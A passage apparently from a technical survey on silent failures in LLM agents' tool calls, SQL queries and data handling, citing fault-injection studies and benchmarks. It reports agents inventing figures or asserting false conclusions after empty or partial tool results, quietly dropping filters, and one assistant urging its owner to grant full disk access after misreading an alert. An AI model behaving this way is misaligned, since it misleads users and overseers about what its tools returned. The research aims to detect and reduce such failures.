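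Suppose a system has 10,000 records. If direct conversion has a 1% chance of getting each record wrong, it produces about 100 wrong records, scattered among the others. Someone who compares 50 random records with their originals has only about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of finding an error, and correcting that record doesn't fix the others. If the adapter has a 1% chance of getting every record wrong and otherwise makes no errors, the expected number of wrong records is also 100, but checking any one record against its original exposes the fault, and correcting the adapter removes it. If nobody checks, the fault takes effect everywhere at once, as Moonwell's missing multiplication did.

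This advantage disappears if the adapter fails on only some records. In John Deere's format, each area comes with its unit. A model that sees a record in hectares might write code that always multiplies by 2.47105 to get acres. The code would be right until a record arrived already in acres, which it would wrongly multiply too. With direct conversion, the model sees the unit each time. An adapter that converts Amsterdam times to UTC by subtracting two hours is likewise correct in June but wrong in December.

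Larsen and Moghaddam say the adapter's trial run catches errors that would pass silently in direct conversion. A trial run on one sample catches code that crashes, but it can't detect a wrong conversion factor unless someone supplies the expected value, and it can't reveal problems with units or dates missing from the sample. It is safer to have the adapter read the unit field and stop at any unit not on its list, but this works only if the source states its units.

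## How models turn a request into a call or a database query

A model can also misstate a person's request when it writes a tool call or a database query. Li and colleagues measured how commercial services respond to values they do not recognise, and what agents then tell their users. Researchers have found similar errors in database queries.

### Four calls to one people-search service

Li and colleagues sent four requests to a service that finds people by job and employer. The requests differed only in how they specified seniority and company size:

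| Seniority | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Not given | 160,884 |

This service writes the range from 51 to 200 employees as `51,200`. All four replies had the status code 200 and no error message.

The request for `vice_president` returned nothing because the service's controlled vocabulary has only `vp`. The schema declares the field as plain text, so both forms are valid, and an agent could conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. When the company-size range contained a hyphen, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. Only 28,417 of them (about 18%) work at companies of the right size. Li and colleagues call this a silent drop, because the service ignores part of a request and returns a normal-looking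 answer to a broader one. They consider it more dangerous than an empty list, which might make a careful user suspicious.

### A probe with three calls

To identify such failures, Li and colleagues compare three calls for each parameter. The base call, C, leaves the parameter out. Call A adds a valid value, and call B adds an altered version of that value. Software compares the replies by the number of results and the identity of the first five:

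| Reply to B | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same as A | Correctly interpreted |
| Empty, although A is not | Silent empty |
| Same as C | Silent drop |
| Anything else | Silent coercion |

For company size, C returned 160,884 records, A (`51,200`) returned 28,417, and B (`51-200`) returned 160,884. B matches C, so this is a silent drop. It would have been a silent coercion if the server had read the range as, for example, a minimum of 51 employees and returned a third number.

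The altered values imitate what a model might write, such as `usa` for `us`, or a value in capitals. Li and colleagues excluded parameters for which A and C gave the same reply, because a drop would be undetectable. They made each base call twice because results can change between calls, as when one count went from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042. They also repeated every apparent rejection, since one vendor used the same status code for an invalid value and for too many requests.

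### Which parameters fail silently

The probe tested 219 altered values on 71 parameters from 27 vendors. The server interpreted the value correctly in 47 cases. The other results depended on how the vendor had published the constraint. When the vendor had put it in the schema in a form that software can check, such as a list of allowed values or a numerical limit, the caller got an explicit error in all 111 cases. When the vendor had stated it only in the plain-language description, the call failed silently in 44 of 61 cases.

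The perfect score is less surprising given that all the calls went through Monid, a platform that gives access to many vendors' services and validates each request against the published schema. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor. The result therefore shows that validation works when the schema contains the constraint, but not how the vendors would have handled the same values.

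The 44 silent failures are better evidence about the vendors, because those requests passed validation and reached them. However, many of the tests altered the same parameter in several ways, and five vendors account for three quarters of the silent failures. The rate could be quite different for other services.

When Monid rejected a call, its error message named the parameter and listed the allowed values, so an agent could correct the call. The vendors' own error messages indicated only that the input was invalid.

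Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any machine-checkable constraint, and 7.5% had a list of allowed values. Many of the rest, such as names and search terms, presumably don't need one. But 40.1% of the documents had at least one constraint that appeared in prose and not in the schema. Allowed values were rarely listed only in prose, at 0.3% of parameters in the public documents and 2.4% on Monid. Monid's rate is probably higher because people write descriptions for agents by hand, while software generates many public descriptions from code.

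The authors disclose that they are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid. They argue that the findings reflect badly on the platform's vendors and do not flatter the platform, but the finding that a validating intermediary produces clear errors favours services like Monid. The sample is also not random, since it includes only read-only services that cost at most two cents a call and for which a valid call could be constructed. The authors excluded 42 parameters because A and C matched. The server may always ignore some of these, which would make the true rate of silent failure higher.

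### One example of a vocabulary is not enough

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models from eight families tasks in ordinary English that used three parameters of one people-search service. The models failed silently in only 9 of 178 attempts on the two parameters whose descriptions spelled out the accepted values. When asked for people with a "verified" e-mail address, for example, they correctly sent `valid` every time.

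The description of the third parameter, the department, gave only one of the 18 accepted terms, `executive`, as an example. The models failed in all 88 attempts. For engineers they tried `engineering`, a reasonable guess that this vendor does not accept. When Li and colleagues listed the accepted terms in the schema and changed nothing else, none of 89 attempts failed. Weak and strong models improved by similar amounts, which suggests that they had lacked information rather than ability.

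"Failure" here means a silent failure, such as an empty result, so zero failures does not mean that every answer was right. The accepted term for information security staff is `it`, which presumably also covers other IT staff. Listing the accepted terms can therefore turn an empty result into one that is too broad.

The tests listed only the three parameters the models needed. When the list included all twenty, some models also filled in made-up values, such as a marker for the next page of results. Two models did this on every call, and five never did. An agent in normal use may receive the full list, and each unnecessary argument is another value that the server may reject or misread.

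### What users were told

In a further test, agents could make more calls before answering the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. A separate model classified the final answers in these 94 runs:

| Answer after an empty result | Share |
|---|---|
| Asserted that no such people exist | 41% |
| Asserted this without any hedge | 28% |
| Gave an invented figure | 12% |

The 28% are part of the 41%. One agent answered that "there are no people working in engineering roles at US companies". Another put the number of human resources staff at about 120,000, a figure that did not come from the tool. The agents did not claim that there were no such people when the search returned real data, so the empty results probably caused these answers.

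Only 11 of the 94 runs included a retry with another value, and none of the retries succeeded. Agents looking for security staff tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but never `it`. One agent tried to repair its query by silently dropping the department filter, and received 42,619,384 unfiltered records.

Most of the answers expressed some doubt, which is better than a flat denial, but the user still has to work out what went wrong with less information than the agent had.

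### A weaker request that looks correct

The same experiment on two other services produced no empty results in 355 calls. One service didn't document the language codes it accepted, but this did little harm because the models all used the standard codes anyway, such as `es` for Spanish.

The other service searched for cars. Its documentation listed only two conditions, used and new, but the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars that a manufacturer or dealer has inspected and certified. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 calls. The service returned 21 plausible listings for the wrong category of car.

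Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade, in which the caller weakens a request to the nearest one the documented vocabulary can express. The three-call probe cannot detect it because the server correctly answers the weakened request. The value `used` is legal, and the reply is not empty and differs from the reply without a filter.

No other test that examines only calls and replies could detect this error either. The same call would be correct for someone who wants any used car, so the test would have to accept it in both cases or reject it in both. The two identical price lists in dollars and yen posed the same problem. A test has to compare the call with what the person asked for, which requires some understanding of the request.

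Adding `cpo` to the schema's allowed values reduced downgrades across both services from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176. If a service has no term for what the user wants, the agent can still avoid a silent downgrade by telling the user that it searched all used cars.

### Argument values in the wrong language

A model can also choose the right tool and argument names but write a value in the wrong language. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, call this argument language mismatch. In their example, a customer asks in Spanish to add "pan sin gluten" to an order, and the model sends "gluten-free bread". A search of a Spanish catalogue might find nothing for that phrase.

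One study translated an existing set of tool-calling tasks and tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two selections of them. The model chose the right tool and supplied the required argument names in 91% to 95% of cases, but the argument values were in the expected language in only 46% to 52%, and the whole call was correct in 22% to 32%. On one selection, training the model on correct examples raised the share of calls with values in the expected language from 52% to 79%, and the share of fully correct calls from 32% to 67%.

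These rates apply only to requests where language is likely to matter. Chauhan and colleagues kept 832 requests, about 16% of the set, partly because the untrained model had made this error on some of them. The Qwen2.5 models are also old.

The scoring expects the user's language unless the API's specification requires another. For a Spanish request for a flight tomorrow, it counts "mañana" as right and "tomorrow" as wrong, although a booking system would probably need a calendar date. A Spanish speaker ordering from an English catalogue needs the order translated into English, but the test may count that translation as an error. As with units, the right language depends on the receiving system and cannot be determined from the request alone.

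### Correct calls that other software changes

Sometimes the model writes the right value, but the code that passes it on changes it. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, studied agents that operate programs by clicking, typing and scrolling. In one application, autoMate, the code between the model and the screen replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with a system value of 500, so the page moved past its target. Another application added irrelevant text to a short search query.

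Checking the model's output would not catch these errors, since the model's call was correct. A new screenshot might reveal that the page had scrolled too far, but only if the agent compared the page's position with the one it had requested.

Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications. In 119 of these failures, the agent did something wrong and no crash or error stopped it. A parameter's meaning changed in a quarter of the applications. The researchers started from known defects and looked for similar ones elsewhere, so these figures measure how widespread the defects are, not how often an individual scroll or click goes wrong.

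### From a question to SQL

A database query leaves a model with many more choices than a tool call with three arguments. Most business databases use SQL, a language in which a query specifies the tables, the conditions and the calculations. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, describe the usual steps from a question to a query:

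1. Software selects the tables and columns that seem relevant and puts them in a prompt, often with some stored values and a few sample questions with their queries.
2. The model writes the query.
3. Software looks for errors, for example by running the query, and may ask the model to repair it.

Even a simple question can have several possible queries. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, give the example of a request for inactive people. The column `active` contains T for true, F for false or S for suspended, but the schema says only that it holds one character. Suppose that 80 people have the code T, 15 have F and 5 have S. In SQL, `!=` means "not equal to", and four plausible conditions give four different answers:

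| Condition | People returned | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `active = 'F'` | 15 | Leaves out suspended people |
| `active != 'T'` | 20 | Includes suspended people |
| `active = 'N'` | 0 | No row has this code |
| `active != 'Y'` | 100 | The condition excludes nobody |

The last two results look like a silent empty and a silent drop, although here the database does exactly what the query specifies. Sample values in the prompt would prevent both errors, but they would not show whether a suspended person counts as inactive, which depends on what the user means.

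### A join that counts an order twice

Many questions need data from more than one table, and a join combines the rows that belong together. *Time to Move on* (2026) has a short example of how this can go wrong. A shop wants to know how much each customer spends on electronics. Jane has placed one order for $1,000, containing a laptop and a phone. With slightly different names, the query is:

```
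SELECT o.customer, SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o JOIN items i ON i.order_id = o.id
WHERE i.category = 'electronics'
GROUP BY o.customer
```

The database first pairs each order with its items, then keeps the electronics:

| Order | Customer | Order amount | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jane | 1,000 | Laptop |
| 1 | Jane | 1,000 | Phone |

The query then adds up the amounts for each customer, so Jane appears to have spent $2,000. The tables, columns and filter are correct, but the query counts the order's amount once for each item.

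Removing duplicate amounts would fix this case, but it would undercount if Jane had placed two separate orders of $1,000. A safer query finds the orders that contain electronics and adds each order's amount once. Even that is wrong if an order also includes a book, because the order's amount then covers more than electronics. The query should add the prices of the individual electronics items, if the database has them.

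Joining several lists can multiply the error. In an example from *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026), a customer has three order lines and four shipments. Joining both to the customer produces 3 × 4 = 12 rows, so the revenue total is four times the correct figure and the unit total is three times the correct figure. Both totals appear beside the right customer, and the query runs without an error.

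Repeated rows are sometimes correct. *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (Huang, Damalapati and Wu, 2023) describes a shop whose items cost $20, $30 and $35. Customers bought the first item twice and the second once, so revenue was $70. Tableau, a program for analysing business data, added each item's price once and gave $85. It should have repeated the price for each purchase. To add up numbers correctly, a program therefore needs information about what each one belongs to (an order, an item or a purchase).

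People make the same mistake. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) includes an example from BIRD, a widely used test of SQL generation. The reference query calculates the share of certain playing cards that have a French translation, but it counts a card once for every language it appears in and gets 12.97%. The correct figure is 14,892 of 31,053 cards, or 47.96%. A model that counted each card once would have lost a point.

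### How often wrong queries still run

Shen and colleagues sorted 4,602 queries marked as wrong into 27 types in seven categories. The queries came from four systems that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both long superseded, on BIRD and an easier test called Spider. One category covers apparent errors that were really faults in the test or ambiguities in the question. The shares of the other six, calculated from the published counts, are:

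| Category | Example | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Uses a function that this database lacks | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Schema | Looks for a column in the wrong table | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Logic | Divides two whole numbers and gets 1 instead of 1.416 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Convention | Searches for "legal" when the column contains "Legal" | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| Semantic | Returns the highest view count when the question asks whose post it was | 36.1% | 17.7% |
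| Other | Rare errors, and queries that need a complete rewrite | 37.9% | 56.5% |

Only syntax and schema errors stopped queries from running. About 90% of the errors on BIRD and 87% on Spider were in other categories, which do not stop a query from running.

Some schema errors also go undetected. In one case, the inner part of a model's query used a column that did not exist in the table queried there. The SQLite database found a column of that name in the outer part of the query and used it. This made the condition true for every row, so the filter had no effect.

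Several logic and convention errors come from conversions that the database makes silently. One query looked for the fastest lap in a column that stores speeds as text. Text comparison starts with the first character, so 91.610 ranked above 257.320. Another query compared a code with a list of two codes, and SQLite used only the first. GPT-4o made this mistake more often than GPT-3.5 in the same system (22 times versus 15), although it made fewer errors overall.

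About 40% of the semantic errors on BIRD were in the output, such as a wrong column or the wrong denominator in a ratio. Another 22% were in the choice of tables, and 22% were in the conditions. Double counting has no category of its own, but the two closest types, counting the wrong thing and failing to remove duplicates, made up only about 3% of all errors on BIRD.

The scoring behind such figures is unreliable. A test usually compares the result of the model's query with that of a reference query. Shen and colleagues found that 15% of all generated queries had no reliable verdict, about half of them because the reference query was wrong. Two different queries can also return the same result by chance. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found 688 pairs of different questions in Spider whose reference queries return identical results on the supplied databases.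 With several databases for each schema, only 0.44% of these pairs still matched.

That stricter comparison also makes errors. Two SQL experts reviewed answers from two models without seeing the results of either comparison, so their judgements are an independent check. They judged 15% to 18% of the answers that the stricter comparison accepted to be wrong, but only 36% to 37% of the answers it rejected.

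### Newer models and business definitions

Later studies suggest that better models write more valid SQL but still misread questions. *EntSQL* (2026), a test based on company documents, assigns each failed query one main error. Wrong filters account for 54.6% of these errors, the wrong scope (such as another reporting period or business unit) for 14.4%, and wrong aggregation for 10.0%. In *UniQL* (2026), which covers many database products, most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures came from wrong filter values or wrong references to tables and columns. These studies categorize errors differently from Shen and colleagues, so the percentages can't show a trend.

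*TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) reports GPT-5.5's results on 434 questions about business databases. After the model had a chance to repair errors that the database returned, 90.2% of its queries were valid, but only 56.2% were correct. About 34% were therefore valid but wrong.

The system collects hints from earlier mistakes and adds them to the prompt. On these questions, which it had not learned from, the hints raised the share of valid queries to 99.1% but the share of correct ones only to 58.1%, so the share of queries that were valid but wrong rose to 41%. Hints about quotation marks apply to almost any query, whereas a hint about which of two columns identifies a visitor helps only with certain data.

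Repair based on error messages can only address errors that produce a message. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 corrected all but one of the non-timeout execution errors. It did not correct the semantic errors, for which the database produced no message.

A description of the data helps more with these. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 99 questions about a retail database. The models answered 45.5% to 50.5% correctly with only the schema, and 67.7% to 68.7% with a short document that defined the measures and conventions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, including its own. The direction of the result is still plausible, because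 the document supplied facts that the schema lacked.

One of these facts was that the inventory table records a snapshot of stock each day. If a product has ten units on the shelf all year, adding up its snapshots gives 3,650 units instead of ten. Without the document, models often made this mistake and got totals about 1,000 times too high, which fits a database that covers three years. The document's instruction to use the latest snapshot for each product and store corrected nearly all the answers to such questions.

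## What agents do with a wrong result that looks normal

When a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal, an agent often treats it as fact, and the error passes into the next call or the final answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* traces a case from a personal assistant in daily use:

1. A damaged character in some collected text cut a request short, and the server replied with an error message.
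2. A logging function wrote the error message to a channel that another program read as data.
3. That program stored the message among the findings that a language model was due to combine.
4. The model looked for a common theme and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models). The assistant sent this to its owner as part of a routine digest.

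There was no such crisis. The developers made four repairs, the most important of which was a three-character change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

A single case can't show how often this happens, so researchers use fault injection. They make a tool fail or return a wrong result and record what the agent does.

### How often agents notice

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. The models were a reasoning version and a standard version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In each trial, the test software either left the tools alone or caused a single fault. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth kind returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or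 a list with one item missing.

Another model, which was not told whether a fault had occurred, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. In 226 of the 1,920 trials, the agent never triggered the planned fault, so the results cover the remaining 1,694.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
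| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The false alarm rate in the last row is needed to interpret the others, because agents that flag correct results will also flag some wrong ones by luck. Suppose agents notice a share n of the wrong values and flag the rest at the same rate as correct results. Then 0.588 = n + (1 − n) × 0.268, so n is about 0.44. On this assumption, the agents noticed fewer than half of the wrong values. The same calculation for explicit errors gives 0.88. The estimate for wrong values is rough, because with only 24 tasks the 58.8% could plausibly be anything from 46% to 71%.

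Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to notice. If a tool reports 40 litres of fuel instead of 50 and nothing else mentions the fuel, the agent has no reason to doubt it. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines what fault-injection tests can prove, points out that evidence against a false result may appear only if the agent happens to make the right further calls.

Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling the two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. They flagged 59.6% of the wrong values with this line and 60.6% without it. One possible reason the rate did not improve is that the models had no particular expectation to compare the result with.

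The reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts but changed their next action more often. They were no better at completing the task. The scoring may explain part of the difference in flagging, because it counted a doubt only if the agent expressed it.

### What reaches the user

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answers instead. They gave four agents 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. They counted an answer as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent asserted something wrong or unsupported.

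| Model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

The type of fault mattered even more than the model. When a tool refused access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in a fabrication. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication. In one of these runs, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent added up the rows correctly but assumed that it had all of them.

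The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of incomplete data. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Among runs where data were missing, the rate may be around half.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the tool's reply affected fabrication by keeping the task and the point of failure the same and varying only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal.

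Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it. Their main evidence is that agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs after receiving partial or garbled data. This evidence is indirect, because an agent that noticed the problem and switched to another source would not have repeated the call either. Repeating it would also not have helped much, since the tool would have returned damaged data again.

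Another experiment by Kaynar and colleagues supports the explanation better. When they stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed the same but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. This may not conflict with Kraishan's result, because the standard models in that study could still write out their reasoning before acting.

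Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could step in after an error, and code compared the figures in the final answer with the tool results. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But with partial data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor acted only after an error, and partial data produce none, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. Comparing the figures did not help much either, because a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

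An instruction never to invent data had a similar weakness. It reduced the overall fabrication rate to 13.7% but did not reduce fabrications when the data were partial. An agent that does not detect that its data are incomplete has no signal that the instruction applies.

### Silent faults in longer tasks

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task is a chain of dependent calls, so a wrong result early on can affect several later steps. The silent faults are valid replies with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including these four:

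| Model | No fault | Explicit error | Silent fault | Silent fault, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

In this part of the test, the fault affected only the first call to a tool, so an agent that repeated the call would have received the right result. Few did so unless something alerted them. Even with a warning in the prompt, the models on average completed 81% of tasks with a one-time explicit error but only 28% of tasks with a one-time silent fault. When Zhu and colleagues included permanent faults, the average gap between explicit errors and silent faults was 37 percentage points.

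ToolMaze's warning helped several models a lot, whereas the line Kraishan added had no effect. The ToolMaze warning was more specific, since it described possible tool failures and ways to recover. A negative stock count is also easier to recognise as wrong than a number that is 20% too low. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) raised completion on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% with automatic warnings that listed other tools to try.

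Dip and colleagues found a silent failure in ToolMaze's own software. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the software ran only the first but kept them all in the conversation, so the skipped calls appeared to the model to have run. This may have lowered some of the published scores, but the gap between explicit and silent faults is probably real, because the same software ran the tests for both.

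Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on undisturbed tasks but only 5 points in recovery from faults. Six models from several developers are too few to establish a precise ratio between these gains.

### A change of unit partway through the reasoning

An error can also carry through a model's own working. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish each one. In one version, they changed the unit partway through but kept the quantity the same. For example, in a problem about how many minutes it takes to wash 64 windows, the original working reaches 160 minutes, and the altered version expresses this as 9,600 seconds.

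GPT-4o-mini correctly recalculated the 160 minutes, then converted them to seconds and answered 9,600. If a program stored this answer in a field for minutes, the washing time would be almost a week.

| Model | Original working | Unit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |

On average, the change lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The drop was statistically reliable for Ministral 3B and, more weakly, for GPT-4o-mini, but not for the other models, which each attempted 100 problems. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions do not specify a unit for the answer. A question such as "How long will it take?" can be answered correctly in different units, but the scoring accepted only one number.

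False arithmetic, such as 9 × 4 = 15, did more damage on average (18 points), but its effect shrank much faster as models got larger. A model can detect false arithmetic from the equation alone, but when only the units change, the quantities are still correct, so the model has to keep track of which unit the question requires. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one problem right by switching back to minutes, but it also wrongly said that three hours is not 10,800 seconds.

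### Missing context in scientific databases

Researchers created most of the faults described so far. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for existing ones in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. They define a silent failure by three conditions:

- The tool call appears to succeed.
- The information returned is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
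- Nothing adequately informs the agent or the user of this.

This definition covers more than wrong values, because a missing field counts even if everything else is correct.

Information in ToolUniverse passes from a database through its API to a wrapper, the code that presents the API to the agent as a tool. A model compared the documentation and code for 15 databases to find likely failures. The researchers then ran test questions through an agent and checked the results by hand. They confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of these failures, 52 arose in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers.

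One failure concerned ChIP-Atlas, a database of places where proteins attach to DNA. Its scores come from the q-value, which indicates how likely a finding is to be a false positive:

score = −10 × log₁₀(q)

A score of 500 therefore means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰, which is very strong statistical evidence. The wrapper returned valid data, but the agent interpreted the 500 as a raw count. Scores of 500 and 250 correspond to q-values that differ by a factor of 10²⁵, yet if the agent compared them as counts, it would presumably conclude that one site had twice as many of something as the other.

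With some other databases, context is already missing when the data reaches the agent. Expression Atlas displays gene activity on its website in one of two units, but its API does not return the unit, so the agent has to guess. EMDB, a collection of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. An agent that presents these as the full result makes a false claim because of a technical limit, which Singh and colleagues call silent amplification. They observed that the agent generally disclosed explicit errors, such as a failed login, but often did not mention that a result might be cut off.

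The 91 failures can't be used as an error rate because the tests targeted suspected faults. The agent also ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A better model might know the ChIP-Atlas formula, but it could not recover a unit the API left out without other evidence.

### Misreadings between agents

When one agent passes its results to another, the two may not share the same conventions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario. During a power cut, an agent that monitors the electricity network tells an agent that writes public announcements that "Substation 7 is now stable". The first agent uses "stable" to mean that the substation is no longer about to fail, though it can't yet carry a full load. The second takes the word to mean "repaired" and announces that residents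 can use power normally. Thousands of people switch on their appliances, and the substation fails again.

The word "stable" here is like a number without a unit. A schema that listed "stable" as a permitted status would accept the message. The message would have been much safer if it had included the load the substation could carry.

In another invented scenario, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, and a production agent reorganises the factory. The wrong figure then appears to have two sources, the forecast and the order, although the order was based on the forecast. Reid and colleagues argue that agents typically accept such figures without the quick plausibility check a human colleague might make, but do not measure how often this happens.

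A similar confusion occurred in real use with the personal assistant described earlier. A monitoring program's alert lost the label showing its source and entered the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told him to give a system program full access to his disk.

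### Why many benchmarks cannot show these errors

Many benchmarks of tool use run on simulated tools, which programmers write to behave as the documentation describes. A simulated people-search service would either apply a company-size filter or reject it with an error. The real service that Li and colleagues tested in *SilentProbe* ignored a filter written in the wrong format and returned a normal-looking list. An agent that never questions its results can get full marks on the simulated version because the results there are always right.

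Zhu and colleagues criticise this for testing only the "happy path". *ToolRobustBench* (2026) supports the criticism. Across 15,456 test cases, agents with high scores on undisturbed tools did much worse when the test altered the tools' output, so their original scores did not predict how they would do on altered output. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) similarly found from 27 papers that rising benchmark scores often hide recurring failures.

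The scoring can also hide errors. Some benchmarks check only whether the agent left files, bookings and accounts in the right state. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the account doesn't change, so the benchmark counts the run as correct. In Kraishan's tests, agents that received a wrong value reached the same end state as a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials. Two fault-free runs reached the same end state in 63.3%, so the wrong values had almost no effect on this measure.

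Companies' own tests can miss the same kind of error. The personal assistant's developers wrote one set of tests with a heading format that the live program never produced. All 12 tests passed while users received three messages instead of four. The system had more than 4,000 tests, but a person reading the output found about 70% of its silent failures. That share is high partly because faults that tests caught in time never became incidents and so weren't counted.

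Fault injection removes part of this blind spot, but it needs careful comparison because agents vary from run to run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) therefore inserts a valid but wrong argument into a call and compares the result with a run of the same task without the inserted error.

Fault injection also can't determine how often such faults occur in practice. The risk for each call is the probability of a plausible wrong result times the probability that the agent accepts it. Kraishan's agents raised no concern about 41% of wrong values. At that rate, if 2% of a tool's replies were wrong in this way and errors were independent, an agent that made 20 calls would accept at least one wrong result in about 15% of tasks. If only 0.1% were wrong, this would happen in less than 1% of tasks. Only data from live services can show which error rate is more realistic.

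## Checks against declared types, units and vocabularies

An agent can hardly notice a wrong value without something to compare it with. One remedy is to declare in advance which values are acceptable and have software reject the rest. The table lists such declarations, roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples use the weather record, in which 18.5 degrees Celsius should become 65.3 in the Fahrenheit field `temp_f`.

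| Declaration | Rejects | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Field type: a number | The text "18.5 C" | 18.5 |
| Range: −80 to 140 | A timestamp such as 1782225000 | 18.5 |
| Closed list of units: "Celsius", "Fahrenheit" | The unit "C" | "Fahrenheit" beside a Celsius figure |
| Unit with each number: Fahrenheit required | 18.5 with the unit "Celsius" | 18.5 with the unit "Fahrenheit" |
| Unit types in the code | Copying a Celsius variable into a Fahrenheit one | A wrong conversion factor |
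| Ontology rules | A reading that belongs to no weather station | A reading linked to the wrong station |

An ontology is a machine-readable description of a subject. It defines which kinds of thing exist, how they can relate to one another and which details each must have.

Narrow ranges catch more errors. A range of 40 to 100 °F for Amsterdam in June would exclude 18.5. But someone would have to maintain a range for every place and month, and software would reject a correct reading on a record-breaking day.

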